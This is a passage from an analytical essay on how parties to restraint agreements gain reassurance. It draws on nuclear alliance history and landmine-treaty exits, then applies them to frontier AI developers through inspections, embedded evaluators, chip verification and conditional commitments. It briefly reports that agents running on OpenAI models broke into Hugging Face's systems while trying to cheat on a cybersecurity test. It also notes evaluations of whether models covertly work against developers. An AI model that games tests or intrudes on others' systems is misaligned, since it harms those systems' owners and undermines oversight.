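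American officials discovered the programme at the end of 1974. The Ford administration threatened to block loans for a nuclear power station and pressed France, Canada and Belgium to withhold technology. According to the British ambassador, his American counterpart had orders to tell Park that Washington would end economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons unless he gave up the programme. These threats were serious because South Korea imported more than half its energy and depended on the United States for reactor fuel. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

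Ford also reassured Park at the same time, telling him that the troops would stay where they were. Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, advised Ford against a Pentagon plan to rearrange them. South Korean leaders said that their future restraint would depend on American commitments. The threats probably explain why the programme stopped when it did, since its foreign suppliers pulled out under American pressure. But Park also received the promise about troops, so we can't tell whether the threats alone would have been enough.

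Later events suggest that the promise mattered. Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 with a plan to bring all the troops home by 1982. South Korean ministers began to hint at a nuclear option, and the CIA reported in 1978 that nuclear researchers wanted to keep it open. Carter wanted Park told that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka thinks this threat was hollow because Carter was already planning to withdraw much of that support. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan, but South Korea was still breaking inspection rules in the early 1980s.

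A smaller episode from 1977 shows how an ally can be unaware of a commitment that already covers it. South Korean officials asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had, meaning a promise to use American nuclear weapons in their defence if necessary. He was astonished, because the United States had covered their country for years. But it had never said so as plainly as it had to Japan.

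### Taiwan signs and carries on

Taiwan had less chance of being reassured than either of the others. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons programme in 1967. By then its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, already expected, correctly, that the United States would seek better relations with China. The United States could hardly promise Taiwan lasting support while working towards recognising China, and it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after doing so.

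Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but kept pursuing nuclear weapons. It bought a research reactor from Canada and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German firm, but the West German government stopped the sale at Washington's request. In the mid-1970s Taiwanese officials promised not to develop nuclear weapons, and Kissinger told the American ambassador not to express satisfaction. Under Carter, the United States demanded that Taiwan hand over its plutonium and stop all work leading to weapons material. Taiwan gave in, but in 1978 American officials found a secret enrichment project. In the 1980s a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute, who was working for American intelligence, revealed another effort. The United States had it shut down and threatened to cut off a vital supply to force Taiwan to close its reactor.

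So threats worked on Taiwan several times, but none ended the problem permanently. Lanoszka gives more credit to the spies who kept finding new projects than to the penalties. Taiwan's case also shows that a signature is not reliable evidence that a party feels reassured or intends to comply.

### Was it the threats?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, offers a rival explanation for allied restraint, in which a guarantee alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb and the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. In this account, no ally can be sure what its protector will do in twenty years, however many troops it sees today. A threatened ally will therefore want both the guarantee and its own weapons, unless having the weapons would mean losing the guarantee.

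In *Article Review 50*, a largely favourable review of Gerzhoy's article, Miller (2016) gives evidence for this view. Twelve of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. Some hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons, so reassurance should have been most likely to work there.

Lanoszka asks how a threat of abandonment can solve a problem that fear of abandonment caused. Gerzhoy answers that the threat must come with an assurance that protection will continue, or grow, if the ally complies, so that the ally has a way to avoid the loss. Nixon's troop cut gave Park no such option, because he had not yet started a nuclear programme that he could give up to keep the division. Ford's threats did give him one. The same reasoning explains why Carter's threat was weak.

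If this is right, coercion works partly through reassurance, as in Schelling's example. Gerzhoy and Lanoszka still disagree about what gives a protector the most leverage. Gerzhoy thinks an ally that depends heavily on its protector's forces will yield to the threat of losing them. Lanoszka thinks that threat is hard to believe, since carrying it out would also hurt the protector, and that trade, loans and technology give better leverage.

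Gerzhoy and Lanoszka also interpret the West German record differently. Gerzhoy emphasizes a conversation in February 1968, in which Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told a leading West German politician that a German bomb would "tear apart the Alliance". Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against building its own bomb. The politician also seems to have left the warning out of his report to Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty. Lanoszka's argument about this episode is stronger, but West Germany may still have felt pressure, and Lanoszka accepts that Brandt saw a risk of isolation if his country stayed out.

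Restoring an ally's confidence is also hard because the cause of the original doubt usually remains. Nixon cut troops because voters were tired of war in Asia, and his letter to Park could not change that. The letter promised more military aid, but he had to add that Congress would need to approve it. Miller raises a related problem with Gerzhoy's theory, which does not specify how many troops or how much consultation an ally needs before it feels safe. Neither seemed to be enough for West Germany after Washington dropped the Multilateral Force.

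Blankenship points out that when a protector reassures an ally, it also loses the bargaining power that comes from being able to leave. The United States wanted West Germany to feel safe enough to forgo nuclear weapons but worried enough to pay for the American troops there, and it did not fully achieve either aim.

### What the statistics can and cannot settle

These countries drew attention because they caused trouble, so they can't show how often reassurance works. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that countries with security guarantees are significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons because of them.

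*Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* examined three kinds of commitment separately and found more mixed results. It found strong evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that stationing troops does. These findings count against Lanoszka's view that troops matter more than nuclear weapons. South Korea fits his view, since its nuclear programme began after troops left, even though the nuclear weapons stayed. But the paper's statistics cover many countries, and a single country can easily differ from the average.

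Other comparisons suggest that a promise alone reassures allies less than the arrangements around it. Narang found that allies were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when their alliance with a nuclear power was more precisely defined and had stronger institutions. DiGiuseppe found that an alliance with the United States had a negligible effect on allies' military spending without additional signals of support. With those signals, allies spent less, as one would expect if they felt safer.

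All such studies have a selection problem, because countries do not receive guarantees at random. Suppose that without a guarantee, 60% of threatened countries and 10% of safe ones would start a nuclear programme, and that a guarantee halves the risk. If only the threatened countries receive guarantees, 30% of them will start programmes. Protected countries will then be three times as likely to start programmes as unprotected ones, even though the guarantees halved their risk.

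Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen non-superpower members had at least considered them, compared with one of seven in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. This could be because American guarantees were unconvincing, because the Soviet Union allowed its allies less freedom, or because America's allies were richer and better able to build a bomb.

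Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that an ally's nuclear efforts can also shape the commitments it receives. South Korea, for example, received Ford's promise to Park after it had started a nuclear programme. A commitment made in response to a programme may look useless, or even harmful, in a data set that records both in the same years.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. According to Lanoszka, standard data sets include Indonesia because of what its leaders said, but leave out West Germany, Japan and Italy, which sought enrichment or reprocessing while putting off outside scrutiny. Because all three had American guarantees, leaving them out makes guarantees look more effective than they were.

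### Asking allies what they would do

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem because the researcher chooses which situations each respondent imagines. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and foreign-policy specialists in sixteen European NATO countries answered a survey about nuclear weapons. They rated their support for their own country acquiring them from 1 to 5, first in general and then in several imagined situations.

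Respondents' average support for acquiring nuclear weapons started at 1.88. It rose to 2.06 if their country doubled its defence spending, to 2.18 if the United States threatened not to defend them unless they spent more, and to about 2.35 if the United States refused to defend them or withdrew its troops. The order fits the idea that abandonment does more damage than conditional pressure. But the effects are small, and most respondents still opposed acquiring nuclear weapons after imagining that the United States had abandoned them.

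The survey does not test Gerzhoy's theory, because the threat it described was tied to a demand for more spending, not for nuclear restraint. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, and some respondents may have exaggerated to scare Washington into staying. Nearly half named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. This suggests that reassurance matters to them, even if losing it would not quickly change their minds.

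South Korean specialists reacted more strongly in a separate survey. Although 53% opposed nuclear weapons, most said they would support them if a president hostile to allies returned to the White House. The difference may be because South Korea's enemy is closer and more heavily armed. *NATO's Nuclear Types*, which surveyed the public in ten member countries during the war in Ukraine, also found that preferences about nuclear alliances varied greatly between countries. An average across allies can therefore miss an ally that is ready to leave.

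Reassurance can also backfire. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, credible American nuclear guarantees made people more afraid of being drawn into a war that the United States had started, and more supportive of spending on Britain's own nuclear forces. Britain already has nuclear weapons, so this does not show that a guarantee would push a country without them to build its own.

What people tell a survey may differ from what governments do. Before he became president in 2017, Donald Trump suggested that he might tolerate Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons. Yet the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* reports that more than two years into his first term, America's allies were doing little to acquire nuclear weapons. It suggests that the continued presence of American troops may be one reason. The allies' behavior is consistent with Lanoszka's view that allies pay more attention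 to deployments than to a president's remarks, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that most of them never much wanted nuclear weapons.

### Leaving the landmine ban

The nuclear cases are mostly about joining a restriction or cheating on it, but some states have recently left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty openly. Its members may not use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Russia and the United States never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland said two weeks later that it intended to leave too. All five had left by the end of February 2026.

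The four ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that his country faced no immediate threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous future. None of them gave American unreliability as the reason, but governments rarely accuse an ally they want to keep of planning to abandon them.

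The timing partly supports both explanations. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the five stayed in the treaty for three more years. The ministers made their recommendation in the month that Washington briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine, when many Europeans were asking whether the United States would still defend them. But Finnish commanders had raised the idea in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, and by then the war had shown how well minefields slow an attacker. A country that trusts its allies completely may still want mines to hold the border until those allies arrive. Fear of Russia seems to have been necessary for the decision, and doubt about the United States may have made it more urgent.

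Norway's case suggests that both explanations are incomplete. Norway borders Russia, belongs to NATO and relies on the same American guarantee, but it stayed in the treaty and said it regretted Finland's decision. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340, so mines would be less useful to it. It had also hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty, so leaving would have meant disowning its own work. Lanoszka notes that Norway also refused to host American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, partly to reassure the Soviet Union.

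The five had accepted a restriction that Russia never shared, and they left when that difference seemed to become more dangerous, not because another member had cheated. Reassurance about other members' compliance would not have addressed this concern. More allied troops on the border might have, but Norway's example suggests that a government's attachment to the rule itself also matters.

### How far the comparison reaches

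American allies that gave up nuclear weapons could rely on an American guarantee instead. If it held, American weapons would protect West Germany as German ones might have. Frontier developers have no similar substitute to offer one another. OpenAI can promise not to exploit a pause by Anthropic, but it can't give Anthropic the benefit of its own lead. The comparison works better for a government without a frontier developer, since Washington could offer it access to American systems.

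The allies' worry also differed from a developer's. West Germany hesitated over the NPT because it feared that the United States would fail to defend it, not because it suspected Italy of cheating. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about promises of help, and much weaker evidence about whether a company needs to know that its competitors are holding back. The United States was not even asking for the kind of joint restraint that developers discuss, since it kept its own nuclear weapons.

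The landmine ban is a closer parallel to AI on this point. No protector offered its members a substitute for mines, and they joined without any promise from Russia. This suggests that some parties will accept a restriction while a dangerous rival stays outside, at least when they feel safe. It also gives reason to expect that members of an AI agreement without China would reconsider if China seemed to be gaining on them. Advanced AI may be central to a country's economy in a way mines never were, so members could be tempted to leave sooner.

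The evidence on leverage applies more easily to AI. The United States stopped South Korea largely by controlling loans, fuel and foreign suppliers, and a government that controls access to advanced chips could put similar pressure on a developer. Such pressure depends on the target having no other supplier. France had the industry to build its bomb without American help, and did so. A developer that can buy chips elsewhere, or already has enough, would be in a similar position.

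Hedging should also carry over from arms control to AI. West Germany built enrichment and reprocessing plants as part of a civilian industry, and few outsiders could distinguish that industry from an option to build nuclear weapons. The data centres that serve a company's customers can also train its next model, so a developer could hedge without breaking any promise.

The nuclear cases apply least well to AI in their pace. American officials took about two years to discover South Korea's programme, and they had that much time because its scientists were still far from a weapon. Taiwan's efforts lasted two decades without producing one. A developer whose competitor is only six months behind cannot wait two years to find out whether its doubts about that competitor were justified.

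## What makes a reassurance believable

A developer that can't wait two years for the truth about a competitor would learn very little by asking it for a promise, because a competitor that meant to keep training in secret would make the same promise.

An untrustworthy developer may even gain more from a promise than a trustworthy one does. Suppose again that a developer's payoff is 4 if both sides hold back and 2 if both race. If it races alone, a trustworthy developer gets 3 and an untrustworthy one gets 5, so only the untrustworthy one wants to cheat. If the partner will hold back only for a developer it believes, being believed raises the trustworthy developer's payoff from 2 to 4 and the untrustworthy one's from 2 to 5.

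### Signals that a cheat can't afford

One of Kydd's costly signals works only if a cheat loses more by sending it than an honest developer does. If both had to burn the same sum, it would have to exceed 3 to deter the cheat, but the honest developer would never pay more than 2.

Letting outsiders watch all of a developer's training for a year might make its reassurance believable. Suppose the staff time and exposed secrets reduce a trustworthy developer's benefit from the agreement by 1, leaving it with 3, which is still better than the 2 it would get from a race. An untrustworthy developer would face the same burden, but the outsiders would also probably find its hidden training run, so its benefit would fall by 4. It would be left with 1 and would therefore refuse the monitoring.

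In Kydd's model, the gesture is a limited act of restraint that the other side could exploit. A trustworthy state takes the risk because it values the cooperation that may follow, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other side. The concession must be large enough that an untrustworthy state wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would. Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered a concession that a government planning an invasion would have been unlikely to make. He announced that he would cut half a million troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO to do the same.

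Few gestures would come only from trustworthy parties, but a gesture can still reassure a partner if trustworthy parties are sufficiently more likely to make it. Suppose a developer thinks its partner is 50% likely to be trustworthy, and needs to be two-thirds sure before it restricts its own capabilities. A promise that both kinds of partner would always make leaves the estimate at 50%. If 90% of trustworthy partners and 30% of untrustworthy ones would let inspectors in, seeing a partner do so raises the estimate to 75% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.3)), which is above the two-thirds threshold.

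The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it uses up resources now that it can't recover whatever it does later, such as by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized if it breaks its word, such as by making a public commitment that voters would punish its leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

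Anthropic probably gave up sales that it can't recover when it withheld Mythos. That is some evidence that it takes the risk of hacking seriously, but the company is still as free as before to race next year. A contract that let outsiders publish evidence of a secret training run would limit that freedom. It would also lower the payoff from cheating, so it might restrain even a developer in a prisoner's dilemma.

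### Matching the means to the fear

A party that hesitates to join a restriction may have several fears, and a reassurance that addresses one may do nothing for another.

| The fear | What answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "They will cheat" | Inspection | An honest partner may still pull ahead by permitted means |
| "We will fall behind" | Shared access to models or computing power | The provider may cut off access later |
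| "We will be defenceless" | A guarantee of help | The guarantor may not keep its word |
| "We will be stuck" | A right to leave | Partners may use the same right |

West Germany had at least two of these fears about the NPT. The American guarantee addressed one, and the treaty's 25-year term addressed the other. More inspections of other members would not have addressed either fear.

Shared access is reassuring only to the extent that the provider cannot withdraw it. A company can shut off a partner's access to a model within minutes, but chips it has already delivered will keep working, at least until they need replacing. A government should therefore find a data centre on its own soil more reassuring than an account on someone else's system, even if the account offers a better model.

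A right to leave makes parties less afraid of being stuck in an agreement, but more afraid that their partners will abandon it. The usual compromise is to require notice before withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a bomb from nothing. An AI agreement would need a notice period long enough for the other partners to restart their own work before the one leaving got far ahead.

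### How good does inspection have to be?

Inspection can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In the earlier example, the untrustworthy developer gets 5 from racing alone and 4 from joint restraint. If inspectors catch it early, its partner starts racing too and both get 2. With a probability *d* of early detection, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 once *d* exceeds 1/3. If racing alone were worth 10, *d* would have to exceed 3/4. Inspectors therefore have to be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating. They also have to find a secret model before its owner has won, because later detection would not deter cheating.

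### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release and reported how it performed. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they can watch a model during training, talk to staff and follow the decisions behind the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to accepting such a team as part of a wider plan to slow AI down. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside bank employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

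Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord is voluntary and has no rules for how these reviews should work.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying this out. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or internal design, remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent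 chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work for its competitors, could leak the architecture, but it will generally try to share it when a risk assessment truly requires it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can redact material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can then say publicly that it thinks the redactions are excessive. METR is in the top of three tiers Anthropic has set up for evaluators, and those in the lower tiers have fewer rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

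These terms came out of some bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

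A suspicious partner could still worry that even evaluators with METR's access might not see a project that a company's managers hid from their own risk assessment staff, since the evaluators have the same access as those staff. The evaluators would be more likely than an outsider to hear about it, because Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague.

### OpenAI's narrower version

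On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

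Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessment team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

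Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their criticism. thezvi points out that assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A competitor deciding whether to hold back would want that check. Even if Apollo did excellent work on whether OpenAI's models deceive their makers, Anthropic would still not know whether OpenAI was exceeding an agreed limit.

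An earlier investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what happens when the inspected company controls the visit. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

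Evaluators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to avoid offending the developer. The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

### Who pays the inspectors

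Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explains why payments from a company to its assessors cause concern. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and ignored signs of fraud that later brought it down. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a bias towards conclusions that suit management, even without outright fraud. Assessors might also own shares in the company they assess or hope to work there.

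Accenture's position looks uncomfortably like Andersen's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic largely accepts the objection. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the company eventually wants the money to come from a common pool or from governments, and that until then it plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it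 would still have a partnership to protect.

METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet METR was the evaluator that worried about discouraging invitations, so it still depends on companies for access. A law that required access would reduce this dependence further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. The developers will still commission the auditors themselves, so they could choose lenient ones.

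Competitors that agree to restrictions could also each help choose, or pay for, the team that inspects the other. OpenAI might not trust an evaluator that Anthropic hired, but it would have less reason to doubt one it had picked itself. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile sites in this way in the late 1980s. The drawback is that Anthropic would have to let OpenAI's choice of inspector into its building.

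### Counting chips

Governments could also check the chips used to train AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find than software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what one government could verify about another's AI work, on the assumption that a well-funded state might try to cheat.

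Proposals for verifying compliance start with locating the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Chips could also report their own location by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near a given server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in its place.

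Inspectors have to establish that known chips are not being used for a forbidden training run. A data centre could keep a record of everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to check the record. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a forbidden run would need 5 million. If inspectors can account for 18 million, the remaining 3.6 million are too few for a forbidden run. But three such centres working together would have 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for two.

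Scher and Thiergart think distributed training might require inspectors to monitor even fairly small sites. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links with one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers but not the huge volume of updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any of the company's code.

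Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip to compare what the chip is doing with what its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research, but they also recommended interviews and whistleblower protections, which need no new technology.

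Even if all this worked, several things would stay hidden. Inspectors may miss smuggled chips in an undeclared building. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number of chip-hours, so a fixed limit on computing power restrains capabilities less each year. The training-run checks focus on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, but a developer can add dangerous abilities afterwards through reinforcement learning.

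Chip counts also can't show what a model can do. Secure hardware could prove that the tested model is the one a company uses, but the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings of a test. A promise not to train models above a certain size is therefore easier to verify than a promise not to build a model that can help make a biological weapon.

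Scher and Thiergart nevertheless conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements, even soon, if they had enough political will and some cooperation from those they monitored. Verification should be easier between partners in the same country, since a single government could order inspections of every large data centre there.

### What reassurance costs

A partner that feels safe may contribute less, as DiGiuseppe found with allies' military spending. A government that expected Washington to warn it of every dangerous model might see little point in paying for its own testing institute, and a small developer might leave the expensive safety research to Anthropic. A partner that needs to be two-thirds sure before it joins will join at 70%, so raising its confidence to 95% would not change its decision but might well reduce its contribution.

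Inspection can also expose secrets. The people who spoke to Reuters said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second would make inspection less useful for a joint restriction, because a team that saw both companies could judge them by the same standard and tell each whether the other was complying.

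Evaluators can reduce the risk by acting as a go-between. They could see a company's computing records and tell its competitor only that the company had stayed within the limit. This might also avoid the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that could see each other's capability cut more corners. But the go-between then holds several companies' secrets and becomes a target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

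## Commitments that take effect only if others join

Inspections can't begin until somebody agrees to a limit, and a doubtful developer may not want to agree first. A participation threshold avoids this problem because the limit binds no one until enough parties have signed.

### Signing without going first

A developer that would like to cheat gets a payoff of 4 if both developers hold back, 0 if it holds back alone, 5 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Without an agreement, it will race whatever the other does. Suppose someone offers the two developers a contract that binds neither until both have signed.

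| | Partner signs | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 4 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 2 | 2 |

A conditional commitment eliminates the payoffs of 0 and 5, because neither company can end up bound alone. Signing is worth 4 if the partner also signs and 2 if it doesn't, while refusing is always worth 2. The developer therefore loses nothing by signing, even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. If lawyers and negotiations reduce its payoff by 0.1, signing is still the better choice as long as the partner is more than 5% likely to sign too.

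This counts against the claim that reassurance must come before agreement, since the developer can sign without thinking any better of its partner. But the developer gets 4 only if both companies keep the contract once it takes effect. At that point each could again get 5 by racing in secret, and the threshold doesn't prevent this. A company that intends to comply, and would get 0 if its partner broke the contract, should sign only if it thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to comply. It no longer has to worry about whether the partner will join, but it still needs a way to check whether the partner complies afterwards.

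### Free riders and vetoes

A commitment among more than two parties needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose there are five developers. Each one that holds back makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the five, including itself, but loses 2.5 in sales. None would hold back alone, but if all five did, each would be 2.5 better off than if none did.

If the contract takes effect with three signatures, each signer gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while each outsider gets 3. A fourth company would drop from 3 to 1.5 by signing, so it stays out. All five would rather be outsiders, so each may wait for the others to sign.

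If the contract takes effect only when all five companies sign, none can profit from staying out. Each chooses between 2.5 and nothing, so all five should sign. But any company can also block the other four, either because it dislikes the restriction for reasons of its own or because it wants payment for its signature.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled treaties that countries stay in only if leaving would make them worse off. When cooperation would bring large gains, these treaties tend to be small, with no more than three members in one version of the model. Requiring many countries to join before the treaty takes effect may not help, because if too few join, those that did will be tempted to settle for a lower threshold.

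In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely avoided the problem by restricting its members' trade in those chemicals with outsiders. A similar penalty works in the example. Suppose that once three companies have signed, their governments cut off outsiders from advanced chips, which leaves each outsider 2 worse off. The fourth company now gets 1 by staying out and 1.5 by signing, so it signs. The fifth then gets 2 by staying out and 2.5 by signing, so it signs too. Any penalty above 1.5 would be enough to bring in both companies.

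### Paying parties to sign

Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts, in which people pledge money but pay only if the total reaches a target. Such a pledge is safe, but someone who expects the project to fail has no reason to make one. To give them a reason, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) that a sponsor promise a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do.

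If the sponsor pays a bonus of 0.5 to a company that signs when its partner doesn't, signing the two-company contract is worth 4 if the partner signs and 2.5 if it doesn't. Refusing is worth 2 in both cases, so signing is strictly better, and if both companies sign, the sponsor pays nothing. The bonus has to stay below 2, or a company would rather see the contract fail and collect the money. The bonus also doesn't prevent free riding when a contract can take effect without every company, since a company that expects enough others to sign still does better by staying out.

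Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested a version of the idea in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) and found that the bonuses made projects more likely to be funded. Reischmann and Oechssler tested a different approach in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism* (2018). Their players could offer to pay into a common pot if at least a chosen number of people paid in total, and the rules then determined who had to pay. Players contributed more than when they decided whether to pay without setting a condition.

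In those experiments the rules enforced the promises. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) also covers promises that players could break. Groups that negotiated one commitment for everyone cooperated more than groups whose members each made their own. The common commitment helped most when players couldn't go back on it, which fits the arithmetic above.

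A bonus large enough to matter to a frontier developer would be expensive. If four companies signed and a fifth refused, the sponsor would owe all four. A government could perhaps offer computing time instead of cash, but the companies would have to believe that the government would still provide it after the agreement had collapsed.

### What four treaties required

Governments have set their thresholds in very different ways.

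| Treaty | Adopted | Needed to take effect | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the restricted chemicals in 1986 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | 1997 | 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 16 February 2005 |
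| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Ratification by all 44 listed states | Not yet |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 50 ratifications | January 2021 |

The Montreal negotiators weighted their ratification threshold by consumption, so the agreement could not start without countries responsible for most consumption, but no small country could delay it. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if the threshold had been met by then, and otherwise 90 days after it was met.

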